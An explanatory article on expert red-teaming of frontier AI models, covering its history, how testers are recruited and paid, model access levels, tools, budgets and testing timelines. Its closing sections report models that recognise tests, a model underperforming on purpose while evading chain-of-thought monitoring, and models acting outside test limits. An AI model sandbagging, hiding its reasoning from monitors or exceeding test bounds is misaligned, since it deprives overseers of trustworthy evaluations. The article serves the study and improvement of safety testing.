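# Red-teaming of frontier AI models by outside experts in cybersecurity, biosecurity and international security, and its limits

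## What expert red-teaming is and how it began

Red-teaming is a structured attempt to find the flaws in a system by acting as an adversary would. Companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time) use it to learn how someone might use a model to cause harm, usually before they release it. Some of this work needs no special knowledge, since almost anyone can tell whether a chatbot has produced an insult. In expert red-teaming, which is for cases that do need such knowledge, people who know a field such as virology or network intrusion deeply try to get dangerous help from the model and then judge its responses.

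Outside testers, meaning those the developer does not employ, include individual specialists, university groups, specialist firms and government bodies. The main government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Developers publish some of the testers' findings in a model's system card, a report on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans meant to prevent misuse.

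### From war games to computer networks

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, ran simulations for the government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The US military was using the term by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Red teams were partly meant to counter groupthink, since a team allowed to disagree could challenge the assumptions behind a plan before anyone acted on it. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the US Army taught the method to officers at a school in Fort Leavenworth.

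Computer security adopted red-teaming in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. Hired "tiger teams" did similar work for other organisations in the 1990s. Over time, it became standard for teams to agree rules of engagement with a system's owner, which set out what they may touch. Teams also work from a threat model, which sets out who might cause harm and by what steps. For AI, it also covers where the AI model would help. They report flaws through an agreed procedure so that the owner can act before the flaws become widely known.

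Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, regard AI red-teaming as an offshoot of this discipline that dropped many of its practices. They reviewed 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported the preparatory stages found in the cyber literature, such as agreeing terms or scanning the system. Published papers are a rough guide to what companies do in private. The second difference they point out is harder to discount. Programmers can often close a hole in ordinary software with a small change to the code, whereas many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. A finding about a model may therefore remain true long after the developer has read it.

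Majumdar and colleagues object that many AI companies red-team systems they have already built, whereas red-teaming began as a way to challenge a project before anyone approved it.

### Why a layperson cannot judge the answer

Someone who knows nothing about cars could read two fluent sets of instructions for replacing an engine's timing belt, both using the right terms, and find both plausible. They may well be more impressed by the useless set. A mechanic would see that this set leaves out a step, an omission that will wreck the engine, and that a dull remark in the other set will save the reader a day of failed attempts.

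An answer about a pathogen or a software exploit (a way to take advantage of a flaw in a program) presents the same difficulty. It may sound alarming but contain only textbook material, or an error that would ruin the attempt. The dangerous part may be a short practical hint that only someone who has done the work would recognise. *What is Red Teaming?*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, describes a related lesson that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drew from its 2023 project with biosecurity experts. One worrying output is not enough for real harm, which would take precise and reliable information across many tasks. Only someone who knows those tasks can judge whether the model can do them.

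Red-teamers also need more expertise as models improve. OpenAI warned in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that people need more knowledge to judge the risk of an output when the model reasons well in a difficult field. A beginner in biology can catch a weak model's mistakes, but far fewer people can do so when the model answers like a specialist.

### What the model could do, and whether the safeguards hold

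Developers ask their testers to do both capability probing and safeguard testing. In capability probing, testers examine what a model could do for a malicious user without safeguards. In safeguard testing, they check whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop such a user from getting that help.

A good result on a test of dangerous capabilities reveals little about a model's safeguards, and vice versa. A model may refuse every question about a pathogen and still contain expert knowledge that it would reveal once someone got past the refusal. Another model's safeguards may fail at the first attempt, yet the model may have no dangerous knowledge to reveal. It makes sense to test capability first, because the result determines how much the safeguards matter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows that order. Evaluations establish whether a model has a capability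 that could enable severe harm, and a positive result calls for costly protections.

Microsoft tested the two questions in separate rounds when it prepared Bing Chat, its search chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The first round began after the company learned of GPT-4 in October 2022. More than 20 of its specialists explored the model without any Microsoft safeguards, and a small group of national security specialists also had access. The second round consisted of weekly sprints in which more than 50 staff attacked the product with its safeguards in place. The Frontier Model Forum reports that these testers found new risks even though they already had a list from the first round. Other developers give both jobs to the same people. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that OpenAI asked testers of GPT-4o, a model that takes in and produces speech, to explore its capabilities and to stress-test its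 protections as engineers improved them.

Capability probing works best on a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to answer without refusing. With an ordinary model, the tester cannot easily tell whether a poor answer reflects missing knowledge or a partial refusal. A helpful-only model also differs from a base model, which has learned to predict the next word of a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that the outside experts found the base version of GPT-4 hard to use effectively, so OpenAI focused testing on an early version tuned to follow instructions and on the version it meant to launch.

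That trouble with the base model was a failure of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers can do this by asking better questions, letting the model try repeatedly, giving it extra tools or training it further. If they do it badly, they can mistake a capable model for a harmless one.

Safeguard testers mainly search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, so an attacker who needs twenty answers must find a new one for each. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden questions, so the attacker has to find it only once. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets a strict standard for the term, requiring that the method be automatic or trivially easy to apply and that the answers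 match those that unrestricted access would give.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with other available resources, such as search engines and textbooks. Suppose that 2 in 100 beginners would complete a task using a search engine alone, and 5 in 100 would complete it using both the search engine and the model. The uplift is 3 in 100, regardless of how expert the model's answers look. A model that only repeats information found in any library may provide no uplift.

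Clymer and colleagues, who include staff of UK AISI, show how the two kinds of testing could feed one estimate of uplift for society as a whole:

1. The developer estimates the risk if it never releases the model. This depends on how the chance of success grows with the time a novice spends, and on how much time novices are willing to spend.
2. It estimates the risk if people could use a helpful-only version, which makes the same work faster. Capability probing supplies the evidence.
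3. It corrects that figure for the time that the safeguards would cost an attacker, which a red team measures by trying to get a set of harmful requests answered.
4. It subtracts the first figure from the corrected one:

*uplift = risk with the safeguarded model − risk without the model*

The subtraction is simple, but several of its inputs rely on expert judgement gathered by survey, and the developer in the paper is hypothetical. The threat model also covers only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A reassuring figure for novices would not show what a trained team or a state could do with the same model.

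Even a sound measurement of a model's capability does not show how much harm the model will cause. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, treats capability as only the potential for harm, with actual harm also depending on the user's intent, the setting and any filtering of the output.

### Crowdworkers, automated attacks and benchmarks

Expert testing is the slowest way to examine a model and one of the most expensive, and developers use it alongside cheaper methods. Feffer and colleagues compared six early red-teaming exercises and found that some used crowdworkers, people recruited online to do small tasks for pay. Crowdworkers can produce many attacks, and one exercise produced a public set of 38,961. But under time limits, crowdworkers tended to return to subjects where harmful output was easy to elicit, so harder subjects could go untested.

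Automated red-teaming uses one AI model to attack another, and it has improved a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's automated attacker succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13%. The scenarios concerned prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads. A computer can check whether the model carried out those instructions, but it is much harder to check automatically whether advice on a pathogen would work in a laboratory. OpenAI still uses human and third-party testers alongside the system.

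Fixed benchmarks are set lists of questions or tasks with a known scoring method. They are easy to repeat and can be used to compare models, but they cover only what their designers thought to ask. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) consider outside testers most useful where no reliable benchmark exists yet. The testers' prompts can then be used to build one.

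### From DALL-E 2 to the government institutes

OpenAI dates its regular use of outside testers to DALL-E 2, an image generator it launched in 2022. In February of that year, it invited 23 outside researchers to test the model, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The researchers found, among other things, gaps in the protection against sexually explicit images.

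With GPT-4, OpenAI extended its red-teaming to weapons and computer intrusion. The model finished training in August 2022, and that month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, in fields including chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. In its 2023 system card, OpenAI called this work "expert red teaming" and acknowledged that it was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks.

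In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the US government that included red-teaming. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised internal and external red-teaming for misuse and national security concerns, with attention to biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, and said they would draw on independent domain experts. The promise covered major public releases of models more powerful than any then available. In the same document the companies recognised that weaknesses may survive even robust red-teaming, and they promised to reward people who reported them. The Associated Press observed in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with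 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the commitments did not settle who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued later in 2023, mentioned red-teaming eight times and described it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in collaboration with the developer. Feffer and colleagues thought this description was too vague to build rules on, because it didn't specify which risks a team should look for, who should take part or what should happen to the results. The order is no longer in force, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024).

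Governments were meanwhile setting up their own testing bodies, so outside testers could now be government staff as well as specialists whom developers had approached. The UK government published its AI Safety Institute's approach to evaluations in 2024, and Japan's AI Safety Institute followed in September of that year with a guide to red-teaming methods. The British body is now called UK AISI, and its American counterpart is CAISI.

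In November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, gave four purposes for external red-teaming. The first is to discover new risks. Testers of GPT-4o, for example, found cases in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. The second is to stress-test mitigations, also called safeguard testing. The third is to draw on domain knowledge, as when scientists examined how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. The fourth is to provide independent assessment, which is meant to reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest.

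The first three purposes require only skilled testers with suitable access. Independence is harder to achieve because OpenAI says its internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test, and the company also chooses the testers and which version of the model they see.

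## How developers find, vet and pay outside experts

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's staff use a threat model to decide which risks to test. They consider where the new model is likely to be more capable, where earlier models broke the company's content rules, and how people will probably use the product. Ideally, each area of testing comes with a question about who might harm whom, and how. The developer then looks for people with matching experience, checks that they are suitable, has them sign a confidentiality agreement, agrees on their pay and briefs them.

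The risks a developer chooses to test for largely determine who takes part. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own, so it needed scientists and security specialists. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it was more concerned about misleading and biased pictures, so it needed testers with different experience. Testers can widen the scope once they have started, but a company won't look for experts in a risk that none of its staff has thought of.

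Anthropic involved specialists early in its 2023 biosecurity project. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the specialists helped define the threat models, the barriers an attacker would face, and the tasks that would show whether a model could help. This should produce better threat models because people who have done laboratory work know which stages of a project usually fail, but Anthropic still had to decide which experts to ask.

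### Who tested GPT-4

OpenAI looked for GPT-4 testers among researchers and industry professionals in thirteen main fields: chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, fairness, alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend), trust and safety, disinformation, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare.

The Frontier Model Forum counts 41 testers in its case study of the exercise, while OpenAI reports more than 50. Neither explains the difference. The higher figure may include people who advised OpenAI without joining the main group of testers.

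*OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article, draws on interviews with more than a dozen people who tested a model for OpenAI, including a professor of chemical engineering, a research fellow who studied military uses of AI, a community college writing teacher and the co-founder of a video-editing start-up. The testers each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months. OpenAI paid most of the interviewees about $100 an hour, which would come to between $1,000 and $4,000 each.

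If 50 people each spent 10 to 40 hours on the GPT-4 exercise, it took between 500 and 2,000 hours in total. Those hours were spread over thirteen fields, which probably left little time for any one kind of weapon. By comparison, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with its experts on biosecurity alone.

OpenAI acknowledged that its selection of testers was biased. It chose people for their research or experience in the risk areas, which favoured those with advanced degrees or careers in industry. The testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. OpenAI thought this had probably influenced what they looked for and how they interpreted the results. It also thought its way of finding researchers favoured risks already prominent in universities and AI companies. Murgia's interviews support this account. The testers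 were largely in the United States and Europe, and the only African among them was Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi.

The choice of testers can change the findings. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi and found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi. A group that worked only in English would have missed this. In tests on weapons and computer intrusion, a tester's nationality may matter little for judging whether an answer is correct, but it could matter more for deciding what to ask. Someone who has spent a career protecting American companies may not think to ask about systems that are common elsewhere. Testers with doctorates may also be poor at predicting how a criminal with little education would use a model.

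OpenAI recruited more widely for GPT-4o in 2024. It reports that more than 100 outside testers took part, with links to 29 countries and 45 languages between them.

### The main ways of recruiting

The simplest way to find experts is to invite them directly. Paul Röttger, a doctoral student at Oxford who worked on detecting online hate speech, joined the GPT-4 red-teaming group after OpenAI approached him, Sifted reported. Invitations are quick and suit projects that need a rare skill, but they favour people whom the developer's staff already know or have read. This is a particular drawback in security, where some of the most experienced people have never published anything.

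An open call can reach people the company has never heard of. In its call for the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, OpenAI (2023) invited specialists to join a standing pool, so that it would no longer have to start a new search before each major release. It would contact members when a project matched their expertise, and some might contribute as little as five hours a year. The company asked for:

- demonstrated expertise in a relevant field
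- a passion for improving AI safety
- no conflicts of interest
- diverse backgrounds and locations
- fluency in more than one language.

Applicants did not need technical ability or experience with AI. The call listed 26 fields, including biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Nuclear risk was not on the list, although OpenAI said it was interested in other fields too. Applications closed on 1 December 2023.

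OpenAI has since made other appeals for volunteers. Its *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to apply to test its next frontier models. The company has also recruited from its own online community, whose manager opened the talk recorded in OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024) by telling the audience about a possible cybersecurity project. These appeals depend on people hearing about the work, having time for it and being willing to sign a confidentiality agreement.

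Developers also hire specialist firms and research organisations, which bring their own methods and engineers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this as open-ended testing in which outside teams form their own assessment of a capability. OpenAI recruits individual specialists for different work. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, a panel of experts devised their own biology scenarios, tried them on a helpful-only model and scored how much the model would help a novice. Unlike a panel assembled for a single release, a firm that tests successive models can compare them, but it is also more likely to depend on the developer for its income.

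Prize programmes pay for working attacks, so they can attract talented people who lack the degrees and publications that OpenAI looked for in 2022. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty includes prompt injection against AI agents, provided the attack works at least half the time. Developers run separate programmes for biology jailbreaks and vet the applicants. Someone who searches for a week and finds nothing, however, earns nothing and has little reason to write a report, so the developer may never learn how hard people tried.

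Government institutes employ their own experts, so the developer does not choose who does the testing. The US institute, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists a cyber team and a chemical and biological team, and describes close partnerships with the national security community. According to OpenAI, a team from the institute with expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Companies take part voluntarily. The institute employs only US citizens, which excludes most of the world's specialists but makes it easier to work with officials who handle secret information.

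### Background checks and the shortage of experts

A developer has to check both that testers know their field and that they can be trusted. Anyone can look up a professor's publications, but the experience of someone who has worked in secret, or of an applicant from a country where the company has no contacts, is harder to verify. In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI describes its testers' areas of expertise as self-reported. OpenAI's 2023 call for testers did not mention background checks or explain what would count as a conflict of interest.

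Trust matters more when testers have access to a helpful-only model. OpenAI says it gives such access only when a test requires it, and under strict security measures. Testing can also produce dangerous information. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a jailbreak found by a tester could help malicious users if it became known, so they recommend tightly controlling who sees the results.

Some work also requires a government security clearance. Much of the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so a specialist without clearance may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is right. Clearances take time, and developers often release models only months apart. Labrador's *Building AI Surge Capacity* recommends that the US government keep a reserve of technical experts who already have clearance and speed up the process for others. The proposal is for national security emergencies,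 but such a reserve could also help test models before release.

There are few experts to choose from. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes an urgent shortage of government staff with expertise in AI security, though Horizon had a reason to stress the problem because it was announcing a fellowship to fill such posts. A lack of openings is also an obstacle. When NIST updated its careers page on 30 September 2026, none of the institute's six teams was hiring.

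Developers are also competing to hire these specialists, and those who accept are no longer available as outside testers. Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists* reports that both companies have been recruiting experts in chemical weapons and explosives or in related risks. Upstarts Media found OpenAI offering at least $460,000 a year, plus equity, for a research lead on chemical and biological risk. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, that is about $230 an hour, more than twice what most of Murgia's interviewees earned for testing GPT-4. The comparison is only approximate because the lead's job is more senior.

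Better models make the shortage of experts worse, since fewer people know enough to find fault with the models' answers. Some tests now also need engineering skills and equipment that a biologist or a diplomat is unlikely to have. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous it could become if a malicious user trained it further. OpenAI concluded that few organisations outside the major AI companies could run such an experiment, so it did the work itself and asked outside assessors to review its methods. It adopted some of the changes they recommended. This was a sensible use of scarce expertise, but reviewing an experiment provides weaker evidence than repeating it independently.

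Training can give experts some of the skills they lack. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Anthropic taught its biosecurity experts how to jailbreak its models, so it could choose them for their knowledge of biology alone. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the briefing for OpenAI's testers may cover the model's known strengths and weaknesses, its existing safeguards, the risks to focus on and how to record results. When OpenAI wants testers to look for unfamiliar risks, it often gives them open-ended instructions.

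### Confidentiality and pay

Outside testers usually sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see an unreleased model. In its 2023 call, OpenAI warned that projects might remain confidential indefinitely. In 2025 it published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors. One defines confidential information to include the tester's own findings and the terms of the contract. The tester may use the work for research, but OpenAI must review and approve anything before publication. Under another extract, most confidentiality duties end after two years, but trade secrets remain protected for longer.

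Developers have good reasons for some of these restrictions, because an unreleased product is commercially valuable and a detailed account of a safeguard's weaknesses could be dangerous. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and points to reports that several assessors have published after such a review. However, the company whose model is being tested also decides whether the tester may publish. In Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, two people who had tested OpenAI's models would speak only anonymously because of the agreements they had signed.

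OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, though some decline. The company says that payment never depends on the results, which removes one incentive to write a favourable report. But a firm that hopes for another contract still has a reason not to embarrass its client. Unpaid testers have a similar reason, because they too rely on the developer for access to the next model.

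Leonard Tang, chief executive of the AI red-teaming firm Haize Labs, told Sherwood News that models need testers "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". He also said that OpenAI had paid his firm to test GPT-4o and that Anthropic was a customer. This shows how hard it is to find a professional tester with no financial ties to the developers, the main buyers of the service, though it does not mean that the firm's findings were wrong.

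### Other conflicts of interest, and harm to testers

Early access is valuable in itself. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers often have related research or business interests, and that seeing a model first may give them an unfair advantage. Nathan Labenz, the start-up co-founder in the GPT-4 group, shared an email in which OpenAI encouraged him to "explore and innovate on new potential features and products". Such freedom can reveal uses that the developer did not expect, but it also gives an entrepreneur a head start.

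A strict rule against conflicts of interest would exclude many of the best candidates. People who understand both AI models and computer intrusion often work for companies that build or sell AI products, or do research that depends on access to them. A developer could ask testers to declare their interests and publish the declarations, so that readers could judge for themselves. This would take little effort and not reduce the number of available experts.

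The work can also be distressing, because testers have to think like attackers and read harmful material. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can cause psychological harm, particularly to members of marginalised groups. Röttger's job on GPT-4 included asking it for terrorist recruitment messages and advice on suicide. Maarten Sap, an expert on harmful language at Carnegie Mellon University, told Murgia that as a queer person he had tried hard to get the model to persuade him to undergo conversion therapy, but it resisted. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. It is difficult for testers to consent fully, though, when their task is to find out what a model might produce.

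### What developers disclose about their testers

Developers publish more about the size of their testing programmes than about the people in them. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reported more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts, according to a system card extract quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. That averages about 22 hours each, well within the range that Murgia reported for GPT-4. OpenAI had recruited many more people, but the typical tester does not seem to have spent much longer on the model. The total also combines very different subjects, including bioweapons, the planning of violent attacks and prompt injection, so it is unclear how many of the hours went to biology or how many of the testers were biologists.

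OpenAI's GPT-4o system card lists the testers' fields of expertise, but these are the same 26 fields that appeared in the 2023 call for applicants. The list doesn't show how many testers came from each field.

The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions targeted red-teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology but doesn't give the number of testers or hours. It also mentions nearly 200 early-access partners, but they gave feedback on real uses of the model, which is different from red-teaming. The card's contents page lists UK AISI's tests of the cyber safeguards separately from other external red-teaming campaigns, which at least distinguishes a government tester from those the company recruited.

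Some developers name the organisations they work with. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK government institutes and three independent organisations: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Another respondent preferred not to name the organisations involved in its evaluations. A developer may have a security reason to withhold an individual's name, especially if that person works on weapons, but the reason is weaker for a firm that advertises its testing services.

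Common reporting standards could help, but the proposals so far focus on method. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports describe the claim under test, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for misleading results. The list omits the testers' qualifications, how the developer selected them, who paid them and whether they had other ties to the company. A report could therefore follow every recommendation without giving readers enough information to judge whether the testers had the right expertise or enough independence.

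## What testers are given: models, time and information

Even well-chosen experts can report only on the version of the model they receive. Two equally skilled virologists may reach opposite conclusions if one tests a version that answers every question and the other tests one that refuses most of them. Developers also limit what a test can find by deciding how long testers may use the model, which tools they have and how much they learn about how the company built it.

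### Which version of the model

Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access, which roughly follow the stages of building a product. At the earliest stage, testers receive a model with no mitigations. Testing it can show a developer which dangerous abilities are emerging while there is still time to respond. But the model may be as hard to use as the base version of GPT-4 was, so testers may need a helpful-only model instead. The company may have to prepare either version specially for the test.

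Later, testers may get a model with partial mitigations, such as training to refuse harmful requests. They can check the refusals and see what abilities the later training has added, but they cannot judge how well the finished product will resist attack.

Shortly before release, the model may have both its refusals and its filters in place, so testers can attack them together. The test may still leave out the staff and systems that watch for suspicious accounts and ban them. An attack that takes 200 questions might therefore work in the test but fail in the real service, where the company could close the account after 20. Only the released product has all these protections, as well as the tools the model can use, and by then malicious users have access too.

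A company that wants outside experts to test both a model's capabilities and its safeguards has to give them at least two versions of the model. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave organisations working on cybersecurity and biosafety versions with and without safeguards. By default, though, it provides models that are already public or ready for release. Testers who receive only those will learn more about the safeguards than about the model's underlying abilities.

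### How far testers can see inside

Ahmad and colleagues consider these kinds of access enough to assess the risks of a release, and leave deeper access to other kinds of research. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue that outsiders often need more. They propose three levels of access, partly to clarify the EU code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

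Access Level 1 is black-box access, in which testers send the model questions and read its answers but cannot see its internal calculations. Testers can use helpful-only versions and snapshots from different points in training, turn filters on and off, and read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They also receive basic information, such as the model's standing instructions and brief statements about the company's own test results. Charnock and colleagues think this may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model.

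Access Level 2 is grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the model's workings. Testers can train the model further on their own data, see how the filters respond and read log-probabilities. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and log-probabilities show how likely it was to choose each option. If a model would give a certain short, dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, someone who asks 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, a tester can estimate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear.

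Access Level 3 is white-box access. Testers can examine and alter the model's internal calculations, inspect the filters directly and choose how to train the model. The company also shares its full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data and the thresholds at which its filters act.

Charnock and colleagues see two main benefits in deeper access. Testers would be less likely to miss or overstate dangerous capabilities, and governments and customers would have better grounds to trust the company's claims. The drawbacks mostly concern security. Someone who analyses log-probabilities can work out details of a model's size and design, and white-box access might let a dishonest tester reconstruct parts of the model. A malicious tester could also use a helpful-only version to plan a real cyberattack. Even honest testers who work for several developers may carry one company's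 methods to another. The developer's staff also have to supervise the work, and may lack the time or experience to do so.

Developers could reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and giving testers temporary accounts, much as companies in other industries do with auditors. Charnock and colleagues conclude that Access Level 2 is already feasible for frontier developers. The case for Access Level 3 is less certain because, as of January 2026, the evidence for white-box testing came from models whose developers had published them in full, and no outside tester had tried it on a closed commercial model. The proposal is also unclear about time. Charnock and colleagues write that testers at Access Level 1 have too little time to design their own tests, yet give them at least 20 business days, the same minimum as at Access Level 2.

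Testers have reason to look beyond a model's answers, partly because models can sometimes recognise a test. Apollo Research, which examines models for deceptive behaviour, gave GPT-5.5 a motive to do badly by suggesting that high scores might lead its developer to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so its answers alone gave no reason for caution. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and, according to OpenAI, found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test in 52% of the samples with this motive and in none of the comparison samples.

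Reading a model's chain of thought may become less useful to testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected. Apollo Research (2026) had already argued in May that models' awareness of testing makes white-box access necessary. Apollo would benefit from such access, but the Astra results support its argument.

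Developers differ in how much access they give outside testers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight developers in November, relying largely on the companies' own survey answers. OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai said they had given outsiders a helpful-only or base model. xAI's answer is hard to check because it did not name its testers. In a July survey, it had told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of the model then under review. Google DeepMind turned off the safety filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro for its testers but did not report giving them a helpful-only version, so refusals may have hidden some of the model's knowledge. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

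### Tools, budgets and a missed capability

Testers can also miss a capability because they lack tools that an attacker would have. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep track of its work and retry failed steps. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The tasks took many steps, and the model did better when the harness preserved the important parts of its earlier work as the record grew longer. Testers with a simpler harness would have recorded more failures and might have concluded that the model could not manage a long intrusion. This would be a false negative, a failure to detect a capability that exists, and a capable attacker could still use the model with a better harness.

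A small budget can have the same effect. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each one costs money. When UK AISI increased the budget in its cyber range tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that testers describe such a score as a lower bound, because a larger budget might have raised it. Developers may also cap how many questions testers can ask. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of its o3 model had higher limits than ordinary customers.

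The interface affects who can take part and what they notice. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI has given some testers API access, which lets them automate large numbers of attempts. Others have used the consumer product, which is closer to what the public will see, or a feedback platform that displays several answers side by side. A biologist who cannot write code may get little out of API access. OpenAI now asks outside teams that test capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, its coding agent, so that they do not rely only on a stripped-down interface.

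More realistic tests can create new risks. In July 2026 UK AISI gave models live internet access and turned off their cyber filters to make a test more like a real attack. Some models then acted outside the limits of the test. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would review how it handles requests for internet access and for reduced safeguards. Tighter rules might prevent accidents, but they could leave testers with fewer resources than the attackers they are meant to imitate.

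### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some recent tests were given less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

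*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists only tests whose length is public, and its figures support the claim that some testers had only days. An AI model did the research and a person spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors. The table below includes tests by METR, which measures how well models work on their own, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

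| Model | Release | Outside tester | Reported testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

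Short tests were therefore happening before the press reports, and they have continued since. METR had longer to test GPT-5, but the testers and subjects differ too much to establish a trend. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, for roughly three days, though this figure is less reliable.

The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker. OpenAI began recruiting testers about seven months before that model's launch but did not state how long any of them had access. A shorter testing period also does not always mean less work. Murgia's interviewees each spent only 10 to 40 hours over several months, while someone working eight hours a day for eight days would put in 64.

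Testers still need calendar time to notice that a test has gone wrong, fix it and run it again. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have to rely on methods they already have. The EU code treats 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most tests, which is longer than any testing time in the table. Some developers report longer access elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute lists between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than five for xAI's Grok-4.

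Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. This was more useful to readers than a hurried report of no problems. Models can also be tested outside the rush before a launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, during a four-week assessment window. METR was assessing the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions, but outside experts could test for misuse in the same way.

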